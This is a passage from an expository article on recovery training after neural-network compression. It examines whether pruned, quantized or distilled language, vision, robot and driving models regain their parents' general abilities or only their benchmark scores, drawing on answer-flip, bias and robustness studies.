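# Does Recovery Training After Compression Restore a Model's Capabilities or Only Its Scores?

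## What is recovery training, and what would count as success?

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the output is useful. A large language model has billions of weights, and each one takes up memory and adds computing time whenever the model runs. Model compression reduces the memory or computing time a trained network needs by removing weights or storing them less precisely. The compressed network usually performs worse, so engineers often train it again for a comparatively short time to regain what it lost. This second round is called recovery training, though some papers call it healing or retraining.

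Recovery training usually raises the compressed network's test scores, sometimes to the level of the original. It is harder to tell whether the training restored the original network's general abilities or mainly fitted the smaller network to the kinds of text and questions used to test it.

### From parent model to recovered model

An engineer starts with a trained network, the parent model, chooses a rule that ranks its parts by importance, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The result is the compressed model. The engineer then trains the compressed model on a further set of examples or prompts, the recovery data, to produce the recovered model.

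In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia applied these steps to a parent model with 8 billion weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For one version, they ran 1,024 sample texts through the network, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and removed the weakest. This version kept all 32 layers, but the vector passed between them shrank from 4,096 numbers to 3,072. Another version kept the full width and lost 16 consecutive layers. The team picked these by looking for the block whose removal least reduced the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. They also report the finished model's WinoGrande score, so one of the tests used to evaluate the model had some influence on it before recovery training began. Both versions ended up with about 4.5 billion weights, and the team trained each on 94 billion tokens (a token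 is a word or a piece of one), compared with the 15 trillion Meta had used to train the parent.

*Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, describes repeating the same steps. The company pruned a parent model from 24 billion weights to 14 billion and trained the result, then did the same to reach 8 billion and again to reach 3 billion.

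Structured pruning removes whole parts of a network, either entire layers (depth pruning) or channels within them (width pruning), and leaves a smaller network of the ordinary kind. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, wherever they sit, and keeps the network's shape. Wanda, a popular method of unstructured pruning, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and zeroes the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores 2, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. 2:4 sparsity is a compromise that zeroes two weights in every group of four, a pattern that some graphics chips can exploit. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares six pruning methods and points out that, at the same share of weights removed, finer-grained pruning preserves more of the parent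 model's performance but speeds it up less.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so a weight of 0.37 might be rounded to 0.4. At 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4. The damage is often small. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) found that, without recovery training, 4-bit quantization lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.8% to 66.9%, while zeroing half its weights in the 2:4 pattern lowered it to 54.8%. That gap probably explains why most work on recovery deals with pruning.

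The engineer must then decide which weights to train. Fine-tuning can update all of them, but this takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model. The usual lighter alternative is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. *LLM-Pruner* (2023) used LoRA at this rank on about 50,000 examples, and recovery took roughly two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. Two passes through the examples worked best, and more made the model worse.

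Recovery methods also differ in what they train the model to match. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to give high probability to the token that comes next in the recovery data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the text is "she put the kettle on the stove". Fine-tuning raises the probability of "stove" alone. A teacher might give 60% to "stove", 25% to "hob" and 5% to "table", and distillation trains the student to match the whole distribution, usually by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The teacher is normally the parent, but it can be a different model. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama models and used Google's larger Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. When the teacher isn't the parent,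 the gains may include capabilities the parent never had.

### What "original data" means

The natural data for recovery training would be the text the parent model was trained on, but that text is rarely available. Of nine prominent models that Williams and colleagues listed in 2024, six had public weights and only two, Falcon and OLMo, had public training data. Developers withhold the data because of concerns about copyright and privacy, and even published collections can become unavailable. The Pile, a large open corpus, is no longer distributed because of copyright violations.

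So researchers use substitutes. One is general text from the web or books. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) draws 120,000 samples from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and *LoRAShear* (2023) combines web pages, Wikipedia and two collections of books as a stand-in for Llama's pretraining data. Another is instruction data, especially Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. *Compresso* (2023) cites limited access to the parent's training data as its reason for using a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4. The wording in this literature can be misleading. For example, "original dataset" in *PASER* (2025), a method for selecting recovery examples, means the full Alpaca set before selection, not the parent's training data.

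The parent model can also generate the recovery data, on the theory that its text resembles its training data. *COMPACT* (2025) compared training a small pruned Qwen model on 900 million tokens of such text with training it on the same amount of web text from FineWeb-Edu. The generated text was partly incoherent, but it improved every benchmark score and gave the higher average, while the web text did not improve scores on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics word problems).

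A substitute can also change the target. Sreenivas and colleagues found that their parent models were poor teachers on Nvidia's own data, so the researchers first trained each parent on about 100 billion tokens of that data, which they call teacher correction. This changed the parents' abilities slightly. Mistral NeMo 12B, the other parent in their study, rose from 42.6 to 47.9 on a programming test and fell from 65.1 to 62.3 on a science test. A student that perfectly matched the corrected teacher would therefore differ from the model Mistral released.

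Developers who compress their own models avoid this problem. The makers of the Korean model family Mi:dm, for example, sampled their small model's distillation data from the large model's pretraining data, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). Outside such companies, Xu, Lu and colleagues have the cleanest setup. They trained their own 8-billion-weight parent model on 200 billion tokens of a public web corpus, then retrained the pruned versions on 50 billion tokens from the same corpus that the parent had not seen.

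### Measuring what came back

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts running text. Take a passage of N tokens and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p ).

The quantity inside the exponential is the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is smooth and takes little compute, but because it averages over tokens, it can fail to show that a model isn't giving usable replies. When Salim and colleagues pruned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its score for following explicit instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Of the abilities they tracked, language modelling was the last to decline.

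Most benchmarks for compressed models use multiple-choice scoring. The tester supplies the possible answers, computes the probability the model gives to each, and counts the question as correct if the right answer gets the highest probability. In open generation, the model sees only the question and produces text token by token, and the tester checks the result. This is harder because the right token has to score higher than the whole rest of the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1) instead of three listed alternatives, and because mistakes accumulate. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only 37% of solutions without error. Nvidia's 16-layer Llama scored 58.7 on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, against 65.3 for the parent. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, it scored 16.8 against 48.6. The two tests also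 differ in subject, so the larger drop on GSM8K can't be attributed entirely to format.

Two ratios summarise such comparisons. Retention is a model's score divided by the parent's score. The recovery ratio is the share of the loss that recovery training regains:

recovery ratio = (recovered − compressed) / (parent − compressed).

They can give very different impressions of the same result, as the following case shows.

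### A worked example: Lost Component Compensation

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (*Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, NeurIPS 2025) used Wanda to zero half the weights of LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in Meta's first Llama family. They then repaired the model with a new method, using Alpaca as recovery data. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 59.99% for the parent, 54.09% after pruning and 58.83% after recovery. Retention was already 90% before recovery training and rose to 98% after it. The model regained 4.74 of the 5.90 points lost to pruning, a recovery ratio of 80%.

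All seven tasks use multiple-choice scoring. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another. In HellaSwag, the model chooses among possible continuations of a scene, and in WinoGrande, it chooses between two candidates to fill a gap in a sentence. ARC (in an easy and a hard version) and OpenBookQA consist of school-level science questions.

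| Task | Parent | After pruning | After recovery | Recovery ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 75.02 | 71.07 | 72.84 | 45% |
| RTE | 66.79 | 54.87 | 69.68 | 124% |
| HellaSwag | 56.95 | 51.86 | 56.34 | 88% |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 | 65.98 | 65.98 | 0% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 69.19 | 71.80 | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.72 | 37.03 | 40.96 | 84% |
| OpenBookQA | 34.20 | 28.60 | 34.20 | 100% |
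| Mean | 59.99 | 54.09 | 58.83 | 80% |

Retention makes every model here look better than it is, because guessing earns points. Three of the tasks have two options and the rest have about four, so blind guessing would average about 36%, a retention of 60%. The recovery ratio avoids this problem because the guessing level cancels out of both differences. However, it is unstable when compression did little harm, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. The WinoGrande score did not change, while the RTE score rose above the parent's and supplied 45% of the total gain. Without RTE, the recovery ratio for the other six tasks is 63%. RTE's usual test set has only 277 items, so the recovered model's lead over its parent is eight questions, and the paper has no error bars. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with pruning, and recovery training lowered it only to 6.93,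 about a fifth of the way back.

The method works on attention heads, the units in each layer that move information from one token to another. Feng and colleagues run the parent and the pruned model on the same inputs and record how each head's output differs between them. A standard decomposition splits these differences into perpendicular directions, the "lost components". To choose which heads to repair, they pair each question with its right answer and with a similar wrong one, add the estimated loss back to a head's output, and test whether a simple classifier can then tell the right answer from the wrong one using that output. For the 10% to 25% of heads that do best on this test, they train on Alpaca to learn how far to shift the output along each direction, plus a free correction term. This gives one fixed vector per head, which the model adds to that head's output on every input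 while the pruned weights stay at zero.

Each vector has 128 numbers, and LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the repair adds at most about 33,000 constants to a model of about 7 billion weights. Yet these few constants regained 80% of the average score lost to pruning, while LoRA regained 37% on the same pruned model and updating all the weights regained 74%. But it is doubtful that the method restores what pruning removed. A head's directions together span all the vectors that the head could output, and with the free term added, training may settle on any vector that helps on Alpaca. When some of the vectors learned by a version trained on BoolQ alone were translated into words, the top results included "yes" and "no", which suggests that the repair at least partly pushes the model towards the right form of answer.

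### Three standards of success

People who call a model recovered may mean that it scores as well as its parent on some set of tests, that it behaves like its parent, including on inputs unlike the recovery data, or that it arrives at its answers by the same internal mechanism. A model that carried out exactly the parent's computation would give the same output on every input, and would therefore get the same scores. But a model can match the parent's scores and still behave differently on other inputs, and it can match the parent's outputs through a different mechanism.

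Two models can have equal scores and still behave differently, because a score is a count or an average. *Ministral 3* reports 15 rows of results for Mistral's 14-billion-weight model and its 24-billion-weight parent. The smaller model's plain average over those rows is 65.2 and its parent's is 65.8, a retention of 99%. Yet the smaller model is 11.8 points better on the mathematics test MATH and 7.7 points worse on MathVista, which poses mathematical questions about images. It also does worse on trivia questions. Judged by its average score, it has recovered almost completely, but a user who relied on the parent to read charts would not consider it recovered.

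The choice of tests can hide larger differences. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B four times, changing only the 128 text samples that guided the pruning. Without any recovery training, the four models were within 2.85 points of each other on commonsense questions, but their retention on programming tasks ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%. The choice of recovery data can also make results differ widely between tests. In *ShortOPD* (2026), leaving mathematics out of the recovery prompts cut a recovered model's GSM8K score from 62.70 to 8.04, even though the number of prompts and training steps stayed the same. Tests that resemble the recovery data will therefore tend to give the most favourable results, and some studies use few others. For example, *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports strong recovery on data aligned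 with its benchmarks and lists tasks outside that data as a next step.

Two models can behave the same way but compute their answers differently. A compressed model may have to do so because it lacks parts that the original uses. DistilGPT-2, for example, has half the 12 layers of its parent, OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Its makers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2 and then trained it partly by distillation. GPT-2 relies on an attention head in layer 9 (counting from 0) to complete sentences such as "the war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits must exceed 32. DistilGPT-2 has no layer 9, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that it still gets 87.3% of such cases right, against 94.0% for GPT-2, and that a head in its layer 4 attends to the years in nearly the same pattern.

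Even where the smaller model keeps a recognisable version of the mechanism, it may keep less of it. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a sequence of numbers, disabling individual heads to see how much each one mattered. Disabling the head that detects the numbers reduced GPT-2's preference for the right answer by 33% and DistilGPT-2's by 88%, apparently because DistilGPT-2 lacks the other heads that can partly take over in GPT-2. Similarly, disabling a component did on average 2.6 times as much harm in Nvidia's 16-layer version of Llama 3.1 8B as in the original. Haskins and Adams expect such models to be more fragile on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible, but disabling heads does not test this directly.

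A high measured similarity between two mechanisms also does not guarantee similar behaviour. In one classic test, a model reads a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that GPT-2 gets 94.8% of these right and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing, although DistilGPT-2 still writes fluent text. Haskins and Adams ran the same test on the same two models, and judging by their figures, the smaller model again prefers the wrong name on average. Yet their index of the models' internal similarity was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1.

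## Can a compressed model match its parent's score and still behave differently?

In the 2010s, researchers mostly judged a compressed image classifier by its accuracy on a test set. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues asked which images a network classifies differently after compression, and whether it loses accuracy mainly on certain kinds of object. Researchers have since asked similar questions about language models, robots and simulated cars.

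### Pruning identified exemplars

The largest of these early experiments used ResNet-50, a standard vision network, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images. Hooker and her colleagues pruned the networks during training rather than after it. Each network started from random weights, and the training program gradually set the smallest weights to zero until it had removed a chosen share, between 30% and 90%. The network kept learning on its original data as it lost weights, which favors recovery more than a short round of recovery training on substitute data does. No pruned network therefore had a parent of its own, and the team trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the groups.

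To see whether pruning affected some classes more than others, the researchers subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. Suppose unpruned networks average 77% overall and 80% on photographs of canoes, while pruned networks average 76% overall and 72% on canoes. Accuracy on canoes has gone from 3 points above the overall average to 4 points below it. The researchers compared the pruned and unpruned networks using Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups without assuming that they are equally spread out. They counted a class as changed if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

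An image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE) if the label that the 30 unpruned networks choose most often differs from the one that the 30 pruned networks choose most often, whether or not either label is correct.

| Setting | Accuracy | Classes significantly changed | PIEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 76.68% | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
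| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 50% sparsity, the networks had lost less than one point of accuracy overall, yet their accuracy on 170 classes had shifted relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so a small number of classes accounted for most of the decline.

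The last row of the table is a useful check on the others because storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly alters a network. Even so, 58 classes and 2,019 images count as changed. With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes should pass the test by chance. The team also trained a separate group of networks for each method, so the 2,019 images are probably those on which the majority predictions of any two groups of 30 would differ by chance. By comparison, the PIE counts at 30% and 50% sparsity are mostly noise, but the 170 classes at 50% and both figures at 90% are too large to explain that way.

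PIEs are hard to classify even for an unpruned network, which got about 40% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity right, compared with 77% of the whole test set. The team also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They saw several objects in 59% of PIEs (40% of the others) and found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% (9% of the others). Some of the changed answers therefore do little harm, such as a switch from "canoe" to "paddle" for a photograph that shows both.

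Results on altered images are harder to dismiss. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur, fog and noise to the ordinary test images. At 90% sparsity, the networks lost 5% of their accuracy on clean images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% (from 42.2% to 25.3% correct) on images with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. At 70% sparsity, they lost 2% on clean images and 10% with impulse noise. Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that other researchers had picked because networks misclassify them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative drop of 60%, but this is a difference of about 40 photographs, and the unpruned networks also misclassified nearly all of the 7,500.

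### Answer flips

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can ask a parent model and its compressed copy the same questions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) did this for several quantization methods in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They call it a flip when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

One of their models was the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. It scored 63.2% on the MMLU exam questions, and a 4-bit copy scored 62.4%. The flip rates they published imply this breakdown:

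| Parent's answer | 4-bit copy's answer | Questions per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 24 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 320 |

The score drops by only 8 questions because 24 gains offset most of the 32 losses, but 56 answers have flipped, and 80 are different in some way. Sometimes the gains and losses cancel exactly. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the 7-billion-weight version of the same model scored 77.2% both before and after 4-bit quantization, although 6.1% of its answers had flipped. For the chat models, the team reports MMLU flip rates from 0.3% to 13.6%, and most methods other than the gentlest 8-bit one produced at least 3%. Among models without chat training, the highest rate was 28.5%, but accuracy also fell by 8 points in that case.

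Gains nearly match losses, which is surprising because the parent has more right answers than wrong ones, and only one of the three options a wrong answer could change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which for the 70-billion-weight model averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantization changes all the probabilities slightly, which is enough to reverse a close call, and the close calls are mostly questions the model was getting wrong. The 4-bit copy changed 5% of the parent's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance, probably because the right option was often the parent's second choice.

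A much larger comparison supports this account. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Where the top two tokens had similar probabilities, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it. The study also uses total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two models' next-token probabilities, to predict how many top choices will change. If total variation averages 0.05 over a text, about 5% of the top choices differ (the median ratio was 1.05).

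These findings matter for recovery training because a gain of this kind is mostly luck, yet it raises the score as much as recovering a lost answer does. In the table above, training could restore the parent's score by correcting any 8 wrong answers, without reversing any of the 32 losses. Perplexity has a similar weakness, since two models can have equal cross-entropy and still assign very different probabilities.

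It is less clear how much flips matter to a user. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the model's real task closely resembles the test. They expect more trouble in free writing, and there are some signs of it. An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ matched its parent's score of 69.5% on GSM8K, but 12.4% of the answers flipped. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, the 70-billion-weight Llama fell from 7.43 to 7.02 with 4-bit weights. But the 13-billion-weight version rose from 6.52 to 6.81, which the team attributes to noise in the grading, and the same noise could explain part of the larger model's fall. The team also read the replies and found that the 4-bit model rambled more and ignored more instructions, though they call this judgement subjective.

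The same pattern appears with pruning. When Dutta and colleagues removed final layers from Llama 2 13B, or zeroed weights with Wanda, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy barely changed at first. None of these models had recovery training.

### Bias in pruned language models

Flips on exam questions have no particular direction. A change in social bias does, and an average over general text may not reveal it. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, used a benchmark called BBQ, in which the context does not contain the answer. For example, a story might mention a grandfather and his grandson and then ask which of them had trouble with the phone. The right reply is that one cannot tell, and the test counts how often a model picks the stereotyped person instead. Rath and Maliakkal put 12,148 such questions to three models, five times each, before and after pruning.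 With half the weights removed by Wanda, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Stereotyped answers, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |

After pruning, Mistral's perplexity rose by 3.5%, which many engineers would accept, but its rate of stereotyped answers rose by 84%, to 52%. Guessing can't explain that rate, because a model that guessed among the three options would give a stereotyped answer 33% of the time. The pruned model also gave at least one stereotyped answer on 41% of the questions where the parent had given none in five attempts.

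Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda, the method that preserves perplexity best, also amplifies bias most. At 50% sparsity, only the Mistral results support this conclusion. Perplexity rose much more in Gemma and Phi than in Mistral, yet neither model became more biased. Together, the three models support the weaker claim that perplexity is a poor guide to bias in either direction.

At 70% sparsity all three models deteriorated, and each gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 48% and 59% of the questions on which its parent had given none. Much of this change may be due to guessing. Gemma's perplexity had risen from 9 to 68, and 33% of its answers were stereotyped, exactly the rate that guessing would produce. A model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on 87% of questions.

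Quantization can flip answers on bias tests much as it flips other answers. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of 50 quantized models by Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores moved by less than 2%. Rath and Maliakkal did not test recovery training, so it remains open whether such training would restore a model's tendency to answer "unknown" or to refuse harmful requests, two behaviours that general text rarely exercises.

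### Vision networks after full retraining

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, tested recovery training under nearly ideal conditions. They trained vision networks normally, pruned them, and then retrained them on the original data with the same settings and number of passes as the first time. They repeated the pruning and retraining to reach higher sparsity.

Their main measure is what they call prune potential. It is the largest share of weights that one can remove, with retraining, before the network makes over half a percentage point more errors than its parent:

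prune potential on D = largest share removed such that error(pruned, D) − error(parent, D) ≤ 0.5 points,

where D is the kind of image in the test. If retraining restored the parent's general behaviour, this limit would be about the same for ordinary images and for corrupted ones. For pruning of individual weights, it often wasn't:

| Network | Training data | Limit on ordinary images | Average limit on corrupted images |
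| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

With 98% of its weights removed, VGG16 can appear fully recovered on ordinary images but still do worse than its parent on corrupted ones. For ResNet20, almost any pruning reduced accuracy on some types of corrupted images, including those with Gaussian or impulse noise. WRN16-8, a wider network, lost very little, which suggests that spare capacity protects some networks more than others.

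The half-point threshold makes these differences look larger than they are in practice. Pruning ResNet20 raised its error on corrupted images by up to about 2 points more than its error on ordinary ones, or 3 points when the team removed whole filters instead of single weights. This loss of robustness is real but modest for a network with most of its weights removed.

Liebenwein and colleagues then mixed nine kinds of corruption into both the original training and the retraining, and tested the networks on other kinds. Accuracy became much more stable, and ordinary test accuracy became a better guide to performance on corrupted inputs. But for some of the unfamiliar corruptions, the pruning limit was still much lower. The unfamiliar corruptions all belonged to the same broad types as the familiar ones (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and the team suspects that a very different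 type would bring back the original gap. They advise engineers not to prune at all if the input may change unexpectedly.

### Robot and driving policies

*Think Before You Distill* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies policies (networks that choose actions) that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A policy's errors can build up because each action changes the next camera image. The paper tests quantized versions of these policies on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the same tasks but changes conditions such as the lighting, camera angle and starting position.

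The clearest result comes from π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. After one form of 4-bit quantization, its success rate on the standard tasks barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%, but under the altered conditions it fell from 94.5% to 91.6%, so failures rose by about half. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, quantized with a different method, kept its standard score of about 85% but dropped from 75.7% to 66.4% under altered conditions. The size of that drop is uncertain because the unquantized policy's results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 7 points over three runs). A third policy, OpenVLA-OFT, got worse on the standard tasks too, losing 12 points, so testing on those tasks alone would have revealed a problem.

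Ruan and colleagues traced much of the damage to a few moments in each attempt. They let the quantized GR00T control the arm and substituted the parent's action at selected steps. This raised success from 66.4% to 73.8% when they chose the steps where the two policies disagreed most, but made no difference where the policies nearly agreed. Their recovery method therefore has the quantized policy perform the tasks and trains it to act more like the parent at the 20% of steps with the most serious disagreement. This training raised GR00T's success under altered conditions to 75.7%, level with its parent, and the 4-bit π0.5's to 93.7%.

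These recovered scores are weak evidence that general robustness returned. Recovery and testing used the same tasks, alterations and starting states, with only the random seeds changed. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recovery on conditions the policy had adapted to, not transfer to new ones. Some scores also fell during recovery. On the longest of the standard tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 58.2% before quantization, 44.7% after quantization and 38.6% after recovery, even though its average over all the standard tasks rose slightly during recovery. One version of π0.5 fell from 92.5% to 89.3% on the same tasks during recovery, while its average did not change.

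*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) describes a recovered model that failed in a way its passing grade did not reveal. The researchers took a small network that drives a simulated car and followed it through several rounds of compression. They used five test curricula of increasing difficulty: a small loop, a larger loop, the larger loop with pedestrians crossing, the loop with a stop sign, and the loop with both. A network passed a curriculum only if it met every requirement, such as those for collisions, lane keeping and stopping, over eight runs. The researchers set the requirements before they saw any results.

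Pruning cut the network from 73,986 weights to 6,210, after which it failed all five driving curricula. After distillation from the parent on situations drawn from all five, it passed every one again, and its actions matched the parent's closely enough to pass every similarity check. When the team instead drew the situations mainly from the hardest curriculum, the network completed every run with a stop sign but none of the runs without one.

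Irfan and colleagues then converted this recovered network to 8-bit numbers. It still passed the first three curricula but failed both that include a stop sign. The car stopped correctly at the line but, in most runs of the simpler stop-sign curriculum, never moved again. The usual remedy is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt. The team applied it to the same recovered network, again with the parent as teacher, but the network still failed both curricula. This time the car drove through the stop line in four of eight runs without pedestrians and seven of eight with them.

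The full-size parent passed all five curricula after the same 8-bit conversion, and the recovered network passed all five when the team stored it in 16 bits. So the failure occurred only when pruning and recovery were combined with the 8-bit conversion. The recovered network had apparently matched its parent with less room for error, and nobody could have known this from its results before the conversion.

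Comparing actions would not have caught it either. The car that ran the stop line was the more dangerous driver, yet it scored better than the car that froze on the team's measures of similarity to the parent. Relying on those measures would also have meant rejecting the 8-bit version of the full-size parent, which passed every curriculum. Irfan and colleagues note that these results come from one very small network in one simulator, and that larger policies may react differently to rounding.

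### Independently trained models also disagree

Perhaps compressed models differ from their parents only as much as two separately trained copies of the same network differ from each other. Two copies trained from different random starting weights will have nearly equal accuracy but still disagree on many inputs. Engineers call this churn, and they don't usually consider the second copy defective.

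Liebenwein and colleagues compared pruned networks with their unpruned parent and with a separately trained, unpruned network. For each of 2,000 images, they found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the parent's decision, blanked out the rest, and showed the result to the other networks. The pruned networks usually still recognised the object with confidence, but the separately trained network did not. When the team added random noise to whole images, the pruned networks also agreed with the parent's labels more often than the separate network did, although agreement fell as pruning increased. So a pruned and retrained network behaves more like its parent than a separately trained one does, at least for the small networks in these tests. This counts against the idea that retraining simply builds a new network with the same score. However, the pruned networks were still less robust than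 the parent despite their overall similarity to it.

Hooker and colleagues control for churn by comparing groups of 30 networks. Chance differences between single networks largely average out, and the 16-bit row in their results shows roughly how much remains. Dutta and colleagues, and Rath and Maliakkal, avoid the issue because they compress the parent's weights directly, with no further training. The main rival explanation for their flips is small numerical differences in how a computer runs the model, which can change its answer when two options are nearly tied. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips in excess of those caused by restarting the software or changing how it groups inputs. Dutta and colleagues do not subtract such flips. However, their gentlest 8-bit method produced flips on only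 0.3% to 1.4% of MMLU questions, so numerical noise probably accounts for few of the 4% to 14% that they found with 4-bit weights.

Chance is harder to rule out in the robot and driving studies. Ruan and colleagues tested each policy with three random seeds, which is few for results as variable as GR00T's. Irfan and colleagues gave every network the same eight starting seeds, and the frozen car's commands were identical on repeated runs, so chance in the simulator does not explain that failure. But they trained only one network with each method, and a second run of quantization-aware training might have produced a car that stopped properly or failed in some other way.

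Almeida Felicio makes the strongest case for treating flips as ordinary noise. The study compared pruning and quantization with random noise added to a model's weights. At a given distance from the parent's probabilities, all three flipped nearly the same number of top choices, to within about 6%. The number of flips therefore mostly reflects how far a model has moved from its parent, and is weak evidence of whether the movement did any harm.

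The reply works well against raw counts of disagreement but less well against changes in a consistent direction, because random disagreements should largely cancel in an average. The class-level losses in Hooker's networks did not cancel over 30 trainings. The loss of accuracy on noisy images, which both vision studies found, did not cancel either, and neither did Mistral's shift towards stereotyped answers over thousands of questions.

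## Does compression erase an ability or make it harder to express?

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at a probability of 60% and "Sydney" at 20%, and pruning changes these to 35% and 40%. A program that always takes the most probable token will now print "Sydney". Pruning has demoted the right answer, which is still probable but no longer ranks first. If pruning had erased the answer, the model could neither produce it nor pick it out of a list. The test score drops by one question in both cases.

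Recovery training can restore a demoted answer with only a small correction. If one fault has demoted many answers at once, recovery data on other subjects might provide that correction. But the model has to relearn an erased answer from data that contains it.

Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) drew the same distinction in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* and compared two remedies to try to settle the question. They quantized LLaMA-7B to 3 bits, then trained either LoRA weights, which they assumed would restore lost knowledge, or a string of artificial prompt tokens, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and can only redirect what the model already has. The prompts raised average accuracy over nine tasks from 57.55% to 58.79%, slightly above the 58.06% reached by the best LoRA version. They concluded that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than deleting it.

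This evidence is weak. When models were pruned instead of quantized, neither LoRA nor the trained prompts raised scores by more than half a point. Gains from either remedy also fit both hypotheses. LoRA can help a model express an ability it still has as well as restore one that was erased, and the team trained the prompts on 41 million tokens of text, which could also have restored erased abilities.

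### Recognising an answer and producing it

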